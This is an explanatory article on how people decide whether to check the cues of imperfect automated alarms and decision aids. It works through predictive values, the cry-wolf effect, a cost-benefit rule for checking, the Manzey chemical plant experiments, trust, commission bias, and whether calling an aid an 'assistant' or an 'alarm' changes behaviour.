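# Calling an automated aid an "assistant" or an "alarm": does the label change how people check its cues?

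## How automated cues are scored and when checking them pays

Many automated aids examine data from a machine, a process or an image and report whether there is a problem. Smoke detectors, cockpit icing alerts and much diagnostic software work this way. These aids make mistakes, and a person usually has the final say, so that person has to decide each time whether to believe the report. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have examined that decision for decades.

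Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, used a laboratory task in which a participant plays an operator in a chemical plant. Containers of finished product pass an inspection station, where a control system judges whether the molecular weight of the contents is right. A green light approves the container and a red light marks it as faulty. When the red light comes on, the operator can click a "rework" button, let the container pass, or open a menu to view a heat image that always shows the container's true state. Viewing the image takes about eight seconds, during which the operator does no other work.

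The researchers call this device an alarm system. A designer could call it an assistant or a decision aid without changing its lights or its errors. Would operators then look at the heat image more often, less often or just as often?

A cue is the aid's output on one occasion, such as the red light. Checking means looking at the underlying data before responding to the cue. The label is the aid's name. Framing includes the label, the cover story of the task, the colours and the wording of the cues. Whether a new label should change anything depends on what makes a check worthwhile, starting with how often the cues are wrong.

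### Scoring the cues

A red light for a faulty container is a hit, and a red light for a sound one is a false alarm. A green light for a faulty container is a miss, and a green light for a sound one is a correct rejection. Engineers usually describe a detector by how it treats each kind of container:

hit rate = hits / (hits + misses)

false alarm rate = false alarms / (false alarms + correct rejections)

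The operator has a different problem. Operators see the light and not the state of the container, so they need to know how far to trust each light. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alarms that are correct, and the negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of non-alarms that are correct:

PPV = hits / (hits + false alarms)

NPV = correct rejections / (correct rejections + misses)

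The two descriptions come apart because predictive values also depend on the base rate, the proportion of containers that really are faulty. As Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler note in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012), Bayes' theorem gives the connection. With base rate p, hit rate H and false alarm rate F,

PPV = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F).

Manzey and colleagues gave their aid a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 40%. Here is what such an aid does with 1,000 containers at three base rates:

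| | 5% faulty | 33% faulty | 82% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 40 | 264 | 656 |
| Misses | 10 | 66 | 164 |
| False alarms | 380 | 268 | 72 |
| Correct rejections | 570 | 402 | 108 |
| PPV | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| NPV | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| All cues correct | 61% | 67% | 76% |

The aid is the same in every column, but how often its alarms are right depends on how common faults are. Nine alarms in ten are false when 5% of containers are faulty, but only one in ten is false when 82% are. The aid sounds an alarm for 80% of faulty containers and 40% of fault-free ones, so each alarm doubles the odds of a fault, whatever they were before. When 5% of containers are faulty, an alarm raises the odds from 1:19 to 2:19, so a fault is still unlikely. A green light cuts the odds of a fault to a third, but when 82% of containers are faulty, six green lights in ten are still wrong.

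When faults are rare, even much better detectors give mostly false alarms. An aid with a 99% hit rate and a 1% false alarm rate, watching for a fault that occurs once in a thousand cases, has a PPV of about 0.09. A single "reliability" figure doesn't show this, since the bottom row of the table changes by 15 percentage points while the PPV goes from 0.1 to 0.9.

### Compliance, reliance and the cry-wolf effect

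Since alarms and non-alarms can differ so much in quality, it makes sense to study people's responses to them separately. In an experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), Joachim Meyer found signs that the two kinds of response are distinct. He built a general analysis around this distinction in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). Compliance is acting on an alarm as if the problem were real, and reliance is taking no action as long as the aid gives no alarm. A pilot who switches on the de-icing system at every icing alert is complying, and one who never thinks about ice until the alert sounds is relying.

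Wiczorek and colleagues explain that, in principle, compliance should depend only on the PPV and reliance only on the NPV, because the accuracy of the green lights does not affect whether a given red light is correct. People do not always separate the two, and in some experiments false alarms lowered reliance as well as compliance.

The best-known failure of compliance is the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond slowly or stop responding after many false alarms. Shlomo Breznitz published a book on it in 1984. Manzey and colleagues summarise two laboratory studies from 1995 that linked it to the PPV. In one, by Getty and colleagues, people responded promptly when the PPV was 0.39 or more and clearly more slowly when it was 0.25. In the other, Bliss and colleagues used PPVs of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 and found that most participants answered a share of alarms that roughly matched the share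 that were true, which psychologists call probability matching. Only about one in ten answered nearly all the alarms or nearly none.

Ignoring alarms that are often false, known as the cry-wolf effect, isn't always carelessness, because it can produce the most correct responses. Suppose an aid has a PPV of 0.25, meaning a quarter of its alarms are real, both kinds of error carry equal penalties, and the operator can't check. Someone who ignores every alarm is right 75% of the time, while someone who matches their response rate to the PPV, answering a random quarter of the alarms, is right 62.5% of the time. But ignoring every alarm also means missing every fault the aid catches, which no safety engineer would accept if a fault meant an explosion. An operator who can check an alarm no longer has to guess whether to answer it or ignore it.

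### When a check pays

Suppose a right answer is worth G points more than a wrong one. An operator who does not look will choose the response that is likelier to be right, and will still be wrong with some probability e. After an alarm, e is the smaller of PPV and 1 − PPV, and after a non-alarm it is the smaller of NPV and 1 − NPV. Looking at the data reduces the chance of error to r but costs c points in time or neglected work. Counting from the value of a wrong answer, responding at once is worth G(1 − e) on average, and checking is worth G(1 − r) − c. Checking is therefore better when

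G(e − r) > c.

If the check is perfect, r is zero and the condition becomes e > c/G. Alarms are then worth checking when their PPV is between c/G and 1 − c/G. Below that range the operator should ignore them, and above it the operator should comply without checking. Schuler (2024) presents this case in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, a University of Michigan dissertation, and credits it to Yang. In Schuler's illustration, a right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses, and a check deducts half that amount. For example, if a right answer gains 2 points, a wrong one loses 2 and a check deducts 1, then G is 4 and alarms are worth checking when their PPV is between 0.25 and 0.75.

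These numbers are close to the ones in the chemical plant. Manzey and colleagues gave 2 points for a correct response to a container and took away 2 for a wrong one. Checking didn't deduct points, but it kept participants from a side task that earned 1.5 points per order. Without checks, and at the lower PPVs, participants completed about 75 orders in a 13-minute block, so losing eight seconds meant losing a little over one point. By this rough estimate, checking raises the expected score when the PPV is between about 0.3 and 0.7.

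Checking may also not be worthwhile at any PPV. With two responses and equal stakes, e never exceeds one half, so checking is never worthwhile if it loses more than half of G. In Schuler's drone surveillance task, participants could gain 5 points by judging correctly whether a threat was present, so a check could gain them at most 2.5 points on average. Schuler estimated that looking at the images lost them 3.97 points on a parallel tracking task, but they still checked a large share of the alarms. The estimate compares trials in which people chose to look with trials in which they did not, so part of the difference may reflect who looked and when.

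In practice, a miss and a false alarm are seldom equally bad. Suppose a miss loses M points relative to a right answer, and a false alarm loses A points. If the check is perfect, checking after an alarm is worthwhile when both PPV × M > c, so that ignoring the alarm would lose more on average than checking, and (1 − PPV) × A > c, so that obeying it unchecked would also lose more. When M is very large and A is small, the second condition fails and the best policy is to obey every alarm. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) gives an industrial example, in which a sensor signals that a milk container is empty and the operator starts a cleaning process. Given the costs and probabilities, the operator should start cleaning at every alert, even one that looks false, so there is no benefit in forming an opinion about whether the alert is right.

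The discussion so far has assumed a perfect check, but checks outside the laboratory are often imperfect. If checking still leaves a 10% chance of error, the band in Schuler's illustration shrinks from 0.25–0.75 to 0.35–0.65. In *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, Meyer and Kuchar (2020) treat the person and the aid as two imperfect detectors and calculate how well they can perform together. They measure each detector's sensitivity as d′, the distance in standard deviations between the readings that faulty and sound items produce. A person and an aid with a d′ of 1 each can reach about 1.3 together. If the aid has a d′ of 2 and the person 1, they can reach at most about 2.06, so the person adds almost nothing.

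Checking a cue may even do harm. Wiczorek and colleagues showed students blurred grids of digits for two seconds, each after a red or green cue, and asked whether the digit 3 was present. With all four versions of the aid, the students discriminated less well than they would have by copying the cue, because they gave too little weight to the cue and too much to what they saw. In the rule's terms, r was larger than e, and in that case checking doesn't help even if it takes no time or effort.

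The same inequality appears in recent work on AI advice. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who can either accept an AI's answer or put in the effort to work the problem out. The person should work it out only if their own accuracy exceeds the AI's by more than the effort divided by what is at stake, which rearranges to G(e − r) > c. A sensible person will therefore sometimes accept an answer they could have improved. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) separates solving a task alone from verifying the AI's answer, and counts repairing a wrong answer as part of the effort of verification. This is a useful correction, because an operator who finds an error often has more work to do.

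### Where a label could enter

The rule includes stakes, error rates and a cost, but not the aid's name. Meyer and Kuchar's calculation also leaves out the name. In it, a person's best threshold for declaring a problem depends on the base rate, the payoffs, and the aid's hit and false alarm rates. If two groups use the same aid under different labels for the same points, and one group checks more, the label must have changed what they believe or what they care about besides the points.

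Beliefs about the aid matter because people act on their estimate of e rather than its true value. "Alarm" might suggest a device that gives false alarms to avoid missing anything, and "assistant" one that is more careful. Either word could change a person's estimate of the PPV, or of how much checking the data would help. The effect should be strongest at the start and fade as people learn how often the aid is right. But an operator who never checks and gets no feedback may keep a mistaken first impression for a long time.

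How bad a miss feels can also change whether people check, even when all their beliefs are correct. If an alarm has a PPV of 0.1, a check loses 1 point and a miss loses 4, then ignoring the alarm loses 0.4 points on average, which is less than checking loses. But an operator who feels a miss as a loss of more than 10 points should check it, and the word "alarm", or a story about a chemical plant, might well produce that feeling. Manzey and colleagues raised this possibility when their participants kept checking alarms that were nearly always false. They also offered a rival explanation, that people forgive themselves more easily for an error made in following an aid than for one made in going against it. Günzler and Manzey call this commission bias.

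All this assumes that people weigh costs and chances at least roughly. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, point out that models of this type assume a rational user who knows the system perfectly, and that real users depart from them. Probability matching is one such departure. Automatically reacting to anything called an alarm would be another, though that could also be described as a very strong aversion to missing something.

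### What a clean test of a label needs

To show that a label changes checking, a single experiment must randomly assign people to the labels. Comparing an "assistant" study with a separate "alarm" study can't isolate the label's effect, because the participants, instructions and workload are likely to differ too. Both groups must see the same cues in the same order, with the same errors on the same items. Matching only the overall percentage of correct cues is not enough, as the table above shows. The payoffs, the time a check takes and the quality of the data used for checking must also match.

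A study of the label must keep the display constant, which is easy to overlook. Red lights and sirens carry much of the meaning of the word "alarm", so a study that replaces them with grey text when it changes the name is testing the whole framing rather than the label. A new layout can also make the data quicker to reach, which lowers c directly. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on AI advice, similarly distinguishes cues that make verification easier from cues that make an answer look more authoritative. The cover story must also stay constant, because a miss would mean something different for an "alarm" in a chemical plant than for an "assistant" in a parcel office.

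The experimenter must also record whether people check the cues. Many studies log only whether the final response agreed with the cue, and Schuler explains why that can mislead. Someone who looks at perfect data every time will agree with a good aid more often than with a poor one, because the good aid is right more often. That person will appear to trust the good aid without ever relying on it.

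Both label groups must have the same information about the aid's accuracy, but varying that information for both groups together would tell the experimenter more. If a label effect disappears once everyone knows the true PPV and NPV, the label probably worked by changing beliefs about accuracy. If the effect persists, the label more likely changed how participants value the outcomes. The choice of PPV also matters. In the middle of the range of PPVs where checking is worthwhile, a small shift in belief doesn't change anyone's best response, but near the edges it can. An experiment at a single PPV could therefore miss a real effect, so it is safer to test each label at several PPVs.

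## Chemical plant experiments with an alarm system

Manzey and colleagues tested their red and green lights at five PPVs, from 0.1 to 0.9, in four experiments with 256 students. Every experiment was set in a chemical plant, and each red light came with a message on an "alarm state monitor". Because this framing never changed, the experiments can't isolate the effect of a label, but they show how students checked cues framed as alarms, which gives a baseline for comparison with a neutral framing.

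### The simulated control room

Besides inspecting containers, participants ordered chemicals in another corner of the screen. The computer displayed how much of a chemical the plant needed and how much it had. Participants worked out the difference, typed it in and clicked a button. They had 15 seconds for each order and could call up the next one straight away.

Meanwhile, 100 containers arrived in each block of about 13 minutes. Each one stayed at the inspection station for five seconds and then passed unless the participant intervened. Participants lost as many points for a miss as for a false alarm. They earned money for their points, up to €8 on top of a fixed €7 in the first experiment.

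The researchers varied the PPV by changing how many containers were faulty, and kept the aid's hit rate and false alarm rate constant. Each participant worked with only one PPV. The alarm counts in the table follow from the hit rate and false alarm rate.

| PPV of alarms | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty containers | 5% | 18% | 33% | 54% | 81% |
| NPV of green lights | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.41 |
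| Alarms per 100 containers | 42 | 47 | 53 | 62 | 72 |
| False alarms among them | 38 | 33 | 27 | 18 | 8 |

Before the scored blocks, participants judged 100 practice containers and heard a buzzer after every wrong decision. They then estimated how often the aid had been right and wrong, and the researchers gave them the true figures. Because participants had been told how accurate the aid was, a label could have done little to change their beliefs about its accuracy.

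### Without a way to check

The 56 participants in Experiment 1 worked without the heat image. They could only rework a container or let it pass, so the best policy was to answer every alarm when the PPV was above 0.5 and none when it was below.

Of the 21 participants whose alarms had a PPV of 0.7 or 0.9, 16 answered almost every alarm in the second block. Of the 35 participants whose alarms had a PPV of 0.5 or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms, 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered all of them. The average response rate fell to about 16% at a PPV of 0.1.

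Those averages, which look like probability matching, combine people who ignored nearly every alarm with people who did not. The 16 who answered only some alarms mostly answered more than matching would predict, with rates of 20% at a PPV of 0.1, 47% at 0.3 and 66% at 0.5. Each figure comes from only four to seven people, and the difference from matching at 0.3 could be chance. Manzey and colleagues think these participants were reluctant to simply ignore alarms and settled on a compromise.

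Ignoring alarms also left more time for arithmetic, and participants with PPVs of 0.5 or less did complete more orders than the rest.

Participants overrode a green light less than 10% of the time in every group except the one with an NPV of 0.41. In that group a green light was wrong more often than right, so the best policy was to rework every container, but only two of the ten participants did so consistently. People may find it easier to ignore an unreliable alarm than to act against an unreliable all-clear, though ten participants are too few to be sure.

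### Eight seconds for a certain answer

In Experiment 2, 80 new participants had the heat image. Earlier studies by Bliss, which Manzey and colleagues summarise, suggested that this would affect how people responded to alarms. In those studies, up to 52% of participants answered nearly all or nearly no alarms when they could not check them, compared with at most 12% when they could.

The researchers expected operators to check most often at a PPV of 0.5 and rarely at either end of the range. An operator who complies with every alarm at a PPV of 0.9 is wrong one time in ten, as is one who ignores every alarm at 0.1, so a check removes the same amount of uncertainty in both cases.

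Participants checked less at a PPV of 0.9, where the most common response was to follow the alarm without checking. Four of the 16 participants in that group followed nearly every alarm in the first block and five did in the second, while the others followed between 23% and 82% and checked many of the rest. At every PPV from 0.1 to 0.7, participants checked most alarms, with no reliable difference among those four groups. Nobody at 0.1 or 0.3 ignored 90% of the alarms, and only two people in those groups ignored more than half in the second block.

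At a PPV of 0.1, participants kept opening a menu and waiting for an image that showed nothing wrong nine times out of ten. Manzey and colleagues call this over-checking. It did not decrease with practice, as people across all groups ignored fewer alarms in the second block than in the first.

The over-checking made people most accurate with the least reliable alarms. They made the right decision on 98% of alarms at a PPV of 0.1 and on 87% at 0.9, slightly below the 90% they would have reached by following every alarm without checking. Since the heat image always gave the right answer, they must have let some of these alarms pass, perhaps because the five seconds ran out.

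When the NPV fell from 0.98 to 0.93, the share of green lights that participants checked rose from almost zero to about 40%. In a block of 100 containers, this drop in NPV meant roughly four misses among 53 green lights instead of one among 58. The same drop had made no visible difference in Experiment 1, where participants could not check a container before overriding a green light. Manzey and colleagues suggest that a few misses may reduce reliance more than false alarms reduce compliance. But the share of faulty containers had also risen from 5% to 18%, so participants may have checked more often because faults were more common.

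The researchers found no sign that false alarms lowered reliance. The group with the highest proportion of false alarms relied on green lights the most. This is only weak evidence against such an effect, because in their design the PPV always rose when the NPV fell. The large effect of the green lights' accuracy could have hidden a small effect of false alarms on reliance.

### Whether the checks paid

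The researchers did not calculate how many points a check was worth, but the checking rule gives an estimate. A right answer scored 4 points more than a wrong one. At a PPV of 0.1 or 0.9, the obvious response is wrong a tenth of the time, so a perfect check gains 0.4 points on average. At a PPV of 0.5, either response is wrong half the time, so the average gain is 2 points.

In eight seconds of ordering, participants earned about 1.15 points at the pace of Experiment 1 and about 0.9 at the slower pace of Experiment 2, when those with PPVs of 0.5 or less completed about 61 orders per block. By this estimate, each check loses a participant at least half a point at PPVs of 0.1 and 0.9. A participant who checked all 42 alarms in a block at a PPV of 0.1 gave up about 22 to 32 points compared with one who ignored them all.

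Comparing the two experiments gives a lower estimate of the points lost per check. Orders in the low-PPV groups fell by about 14 per block from Experiment 1 to Experiment 2, or 21 points at 1.5 points each. If participants made 40 to 50 checks per block, each check lost them only about half a point, close to the 0.4 points it gained. The comparison is rough, since different people took part and answering alarms also took some time in Experiment 1. Still, it is possible that over-checking in Experiment 2 lost people very little.

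The difference between 0.1 and 0.9 is hard to explain whichever figure is used, because the gain from a check is the same at both. Someone who cared only about points should have checked at both or at neither. The difference in effort makes the result more puzzling, because a check adds slightly more work at 0.1, where the alternative is to do nothing, than at 0.9, where the alternative is to click the rework button.

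The number of alarms might explain part of the difference in checking. The 0.9 group saw about 72 alarms per block, and checking them all would have taken nearly ten of the 13 minutes. The 0.1 group could check all of its alarms in under six minutes. But a shortage of time alone is unlikely to explain the sharp drop at 0.9, because the 0.7 group saw about 62 alarms and still checked most of them.

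That leaves the explanations Manzey and colleagues proposed, fear of misses or commission bias. *Modeling Responses to Alarm Systems* (2022), a later analysis of alarm-supported decisions, fits commission bias. It used a drift diffusion model, which treats a decision as evidence building up until it reaches a threshold. People needed less evidence to agree with the alarm system than to disagree with it. But it is reasonable to need less evidence to agree with an aid that is usually right, so this result alone doesn't show that people favour the aid more than its accuracy warrants.

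### Longer checks and a third task

If people over-check because checking takes little effort, they should stop when it takes more. The 60 participants in Experiment 3 had to inspect both the temperature and pressure readings to be sure about a container, which took about 14 seconds.

The pattern across PPVs was the same as in Experiment 2, though participants checked somewhat less, and the drop was clearer for green lights than for alarms. Checking was still the most common response to alarms at PPVs from 0.1 to 0.7. Only three of the 60 participants ignored more than 80% of their alarms, while six of the 12 at a PPV of 0.9 followed almost all of theirs.

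These results weaken the case that over-checking is harmless. At the order rates used above, 14 seconds are worth 1.6 to 2 points, so a check would barely gain points overall at a PPV of 0.5 and would lose points at every other PPV. Even on the lower estimate, the 14 seconds are worth about 0.7 to 0.9 points, well above the 0.4 points a check gains at a PPV of 0.1.

Experiment 4 instead increased the workload by having another 60 participants exchange coolant while doing the inspections and the arithmetic. Each exchange meant opening and closing valves in a fixed order, took at least 40 seconds, and earned 7.5 points. Some of the ignoring came back. At a PPV of 0.1, participants ignored most alarms, and three of the 12 ignored more than 90%. Checking remained the most common response at PPVs of 0.3 and 0.5, but following the alarm became the most common at 0.7 and 0.9. When NPV dropped from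 0.98 to 0.93, participants checked only about 9% of green lights, compared with about 40% after the same drop in Experiment 2.

The third task made people behave more as the checking rule recommends, but lost points can't fully explain why. Participants completed about 50 orders and 12 coolant exchanges, so if a check again took eight seconds and delayed both side tasks in proportion, each check would have lost them around 1.7 points. That estimate is probably too high, because part of each coolant exchange ran on its own, yet it is no more than the loss from a 14-second check in Experiment 3. If the points at stake were similar, feeling busy probably affected checking more than the points lost by each check.

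Bliss and Dunn found in 2000 that a heavier workload strengthened the cry-wolf effect. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, a review of research on imperfect aids, notes that people often rely on flawed automation to save mental effort for other tasks. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, telling people how confident an automated adviser was did not help them use its advice more accurately. The paper contrasts this with earlier studies in which graded alarms, which signal how likely a problem is instead of giving a plain yes or no, did help. Participants in those studies had another task to do and may have felt they had less time to verify the advice. But graded alarms do not always help busy people. In *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey gave participants side tasks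 and data they could check, and found that graded alarms had no advantage over ordinary ones when checking was more demanding.

The unevenness in checking was smaller in Experiment 4. Participants still checked significantly more alarms at a PPV of 0.3 than at 0.7, even though ignoring an alarm at 0.3 carries the same risk of error as following one at 0.7.

Based on the four experiments, Manzey and colleagues recommend requiring operators to respond to every alarm when they can't check it and a miss would be disastrous. Airlines already require this for cockpit warnings of a collision with another aircraft. When operators can check, easy access to the data and a moderate workload should keep them from ignoring alarms. However, the participants were students who responded to an alarm with a click. Real responses usually take much more work, and the researchers acknowledge that this difference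 may have inflated the number of alarms people followed without checking. The heat image was also always right, so the experiments did not test how much people would check if the image could leave them in doubt.

No direct replication from 2025 or 2026 seems to exist. The more recent *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* examines a similar question about how accuracy affects responses. Participants looked for hazards in moving road scenes with the help of sounds that were sometimes wrong. When the errors included false alarms as well as misses, people ignored the sounds at both high and low reliability. In the plant experiments, by contrast, responses changed greatly with the PPV. The two results need not conflict, because a driver who is already watching the road may have less use for a warning than an operator who can't see inside a container.

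### Does trust drive the response?

Many theories hold that people notice how often an aid is right, trust it more or less as a result, and respond accordingly. Trust here means a person's confidence that a system will perform as intended. If these theories are right, a label could change how people check an aid's cues by making the aid sound more or less trustworthy, and an experimenter could learn a good deal from a questionnaire about trust.

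*Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2010) tested this chain in the chemical plant without the heat image. The 56 participants match those of Experiment 1 in age, sex, pay and alarm settings, so the data are apparently the same. After practice, participants wrote down how many correct and false alarms they had experienced, which gave a perceived PPV for each person. They also marked their trust in the alarms on a 20-centimetre line from "my trust is very strong" to "I barely trust the system".

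Perceived PPV followed the true PPV fairly well, though people guessed too low at 0.7 and 0.9 and too high at 0.1. Trust, however, was lowest at a PPV of 0.5 and higher at both ends, so people expressed more trust in alarms that were false nine times in ten than in alarms that were false half the time. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that the ratings mainly reflected how predictable the alarms were. Alarms that are nearly always false are quite predictable, but that is no reason to obey them, and participants answered fewer alarms at 0.1 than at 0.5.

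The researchers then ran a mediation analysis. If trust carries the effect of perceived PPV to behaviour, the link between perceived PPV and responses should weaken once the analysis holds trust constant. Perceived PPV correlated at 0.65 with the share of alarms people answered and at 0.30 with trust, while trust correlated at 0.35 with the share answered. Those three figures are enough to work out the weight of perceived PPV with trust held constant:

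(0.65 − 0.35 × 0.30) / (1 − 0.30²) ≈ 0.60

The weight falls only from 0.65 to about 0.60, so trust could explain very little of the effect. Wiczorek and Manzey found no mediation and concluded that people's responses depended more on what seemed to work best than on the trust they expressed.

Their test has weaknesses. They measured trust in the alarms with a single line, and a linear analysis is poorly suited to trust that falls and then rises. Participants also could not compare an alarm with the underlying data, a comparison the researchers consider an important source of trust in ordinary use. In earlier work, Bustamante found little evidence in 2009 that trust mediated responses to alarms, while two other teams had reported close links between trust and behaviour.

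Trust in an aid might still matter relative to people's trust in themselves. On a long-standing view, people use an aid when they trust it more than they trust themselves, and otherwise do the job alone. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) still cites this as a classic account of when people hand decisions to a machine.

Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, tested the idea with 80 students at Tel Aviv University. The students judged from the lengths of bars whether a product was faulty, first alone and then with a red "Sort out" or green "Pass" cue. Half had a good aid, with a PPV and NPV of 0.9, and half had a poor one, with both at 0.7. The researchers chose the bars so that people working alone would do worse than the good aid and better than the poor one. The students rated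 their self-confidence after the solo block and their trust in the aid after training with it, both on the same five-point scale.

Self-confidence averaged 3.48, about the same as trust in the good aid (3.35) and clearly higher than trust in the poor aid (2.53). People with the poor aid should therefore have ignored it, but they sometimes followed it and were less accurate than they had been alone. People with the good aid used it too little. Without feedback on their decisions, they did not do statistically better than they had alone. With feedback they improved a good deal, but they were still less accurate than if they had copied the aid.

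Self-confidence predicted neither compliance nor reliance. Trust correlated with reliance, at 0.31, but not with compliance. The correlation is hard to interpret because it pools people with the good aid and people with the poor one. The good aid raised both trust and reliance, which could produce a correlation even if trust had no effect on reliance. The feedback result is more informative, because feedback made people follow both red and green cues more without raising their final trust ratings above those of people who got no feedback.

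Wiczorek and Meyer's other explanation is that people may treat the aid as a teammate, and feel that they should take some of its advice while contributing something of their own. They may feel obliged to use even a poor system if someone has introduced it as assistance or a decision aid. If so, "assistant" could make people follow bad cues more often than "alarm" would. The experiment didn't test this, because it didn't vary how the aid was introduced. It also couldn't record checking as a separate step, because the bars stayed in view until the participant decided.

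Research on AI chatbots has found similar gaps between trust and use. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) measured whether people changed a decision after talking to an AI. Trust in the AI's competence predicted the change only weakly (standardised weight 0.21), and there was no evidence that the AI's warmth or the tailoring of its replies affected decisions through trust. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview study, students trusted human instructors more than AI but still relied heavily on AI. It was anonymous and easy to reach, and asking it a question was socially easier than asking a person.

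Agreement with an aid is also a poor guide to how much people check it. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people answered questions with help from a language model and could verify its answers by opening links or searching the internet. The researchers varied how finely the model's uncertainty was broken down. People agreed with the model most in one version but checked its answers least in another.

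## A low-risk task with an aid called an assistant system

Participants in the chemical plant task checked most alarms that were wrong nine times in ten and followed most that were right nine times in ten, although ignoring the first kind carried the same risk of error as following the second. The setting could explain this difference, because a red light in a chemical plant suggests danger and people may hesitate to dismiss it regardless of the points at stake. In *Asymmetries in Human Tolerance of Uncertainty in Interaction with Alarm Systems*, Günzler and Manzey (2013) removed both the danger and the word "alarm" to see whether the uneven checking would remain.

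Their participants did several computer tasks at once, including a low-risk monitoring task with an aid that the researchers introduced neutrally as an "assistant system". The aid's cues were correct 90% of the time for one group and 10% of the time for the other. The group with mostly wrong cues worked hard to reduce their uncertainty, while the group with mostly correct cues did not.

Günzler and Manzey report that this pattern almost exactly matched one from an earlier study, in which people did a riskier monitoring task with an "alarm system". Their abstract doesn't include checking rates or identify the earlier study. The plant experiments fit the description and came from the same laboratory, but Manzey and colleagues published them a year after this abstract, so the earlier study may be a different one.

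The researchers inferred from the match that people have a general commission bias, meaning they accept a small risk of error when following any automated decision aid but not when going against it, however risky the task.

The new experiment shows that uneven checking can occur without an alarm or a dangerous setting, because both of its groups had the assistant. The claim that risk and the type of aid make no difference depends on the comparison with the earlier study and has much weaker support.

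### Equal uncertainty, unequal checking

A cue that is wrong nine times in ten is as informative as one that is right nine times in ten, since a person can simply do the opposite. Information theory measures the remaining uncertainty in bits, and it is the same for both:

−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits

In the checking rule, e is 0.1 for both groups, so they should have checked equally often if errors and checks had the same downsides for both.

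That prediction assumes that people consider all three options: following the cue, ignoring it and checking it. Suppose someone never considers ignoring a cue without looking. A perfect check then gains (1 − PPV) × G points compared with following the cue, and it is worthwhile when

PPV < 1 − c/G.

In the plant, G was 4 points, and an eight-second check lost roughly 0.5 to 1.15 points by the estimates in the previous section. The cut-off is therefore a PPV between 0.71 and 0.88. Someone reasoning this way would check alarms at PPVs of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 and follow them at 0.9, which is what participants in the second plant experiment mostly did.

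The same rule fits the other two experiments with checks fairly well. When checks took 14 seconds, it predicts the responses at a PPV of 0.7 only if the lower estimate of the loss is right. When a third task raised the loss to around 1.7 points, the cut-off falls to about 0.58, and following did become the most common response at 0.7. But participants in that experiment ignored most alarms at a PPV of 0.1, so heavy workload seems to have made ignoring alarms an option again.

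This explanation requires only that something stops people from dismissing a cue without checking it. A miss doesn't have to feel worse than a false alarm. The word "alarm" could have stopped people from doing so in the plant, but Günzler and Manzey's participants apparently behaved the same way with an "assistant", so the word doesn't seem to be necessary.

### Fear of misses or deference to the cue

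Manzey and colleagues gave two explanations for the over-checking in the plant: fear of misses and greater tolerance for errors made by following an aid. They thought the second might apply to all kinds of decision aids, including car navigation systems.

Lowering the risk of the task should weaken the fear of misses and leave the tendency to follow the aid as it was. The difficulty is that responses to alarms alone can't separate the two, as a list of the possible errors in the plant makes clear:

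| Error | Type | Response to the cue | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworking a sound container after a red light | False alarm | Followed it | Acted |
| Passing a faulty container after a red light | Miss | Went against it | Did nothing |
| Passing a faulty container after a green light | Miss | Followed it | Did nothing |
| Reworking a sound container after a green light | False alarm | Went against it | Acted |

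Someone who wrongly ignores a red light misses a fault, goes against the aid and does nothing. A person who is afraid of any one of these will check red lights even when most of them are false.

The algebra is the same too. Let M be how bad a miss feels, in points, and A how bad a false alarm feels. A person checks alarms at a PPV of 0.1 and follows them at 0.9 when

0.1 × M > c > 0.1 × A, or M > 10c > A.

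Suppose instead that both errors feel equally bad, at G points each, but that an error feels k points worse when the person went against the aid. The condition becomes G + k > 10c > G. Any checking pattern at these two PPVs that fits one account also fits the other.

Green lights are a useful comparison because passing a faulty container on a green light is a miss that comes from following the aid. In the fourth plant experiment, which had three tasks, passing a container without checking it carried a 28% risk of a miss on green lights with an NPV of 0.72 and a 30% risk on red lights with a PPV of 0.3. Participants guarding only against misses should have checked the two about equally often. According to Manzey and colleagues, participants checked only about 30% of those green lights, whereas checking was the most common response to the red ones.

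This favours commission bias over a simple fear of misses, though other differences could have contributed. The two figures come from different groups, and the group with the doubtful green lights had more alarms to deal with, so they had less time to spare. A red light also attracts attention, while a busy person might not notice a green one before the container moves on. A fairer comparison would use two equally noticeable cues.

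### Goalkeepers and action bias

Manzey and colleagues likened the tendency to follow an aid to "action bias", a term from football research for a preference for doing something over doing nothing. Bar-Eli, Azar and colleagues (2007), in *Action bias among elite soccer goalkeepers*, analysed 286 penalty kicks from top leagues and championships. Goalkeepers have to choose a move before they can see clearly where the ball is going. Given where kickers aimed, the goalkeepers' best strategy was to stay in the centre of the goal, but they almost always jumped to one side.

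Bar-Eli and colleagues explain this with norm theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller proposed in 1986. According to the theory, a bad outcome feels worse after unusual behaviour than after normal behaviour. Goalkeepers normally jump, so conceding a goal feels worse to a keeper who stood still. This is the opposite of omission bias, a preference for inaction.

A survey of 32 top Israeli goalkeepers offers some support. Fifteen said their position would affect how bad they felt about conceding, and 11 of those said they would feel worse if they had stayed in the centre, according to The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society. Those 11 are only about a third of the keepers surveyed. Even among the 15, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in eight if goalkeepers in general were equally divided.

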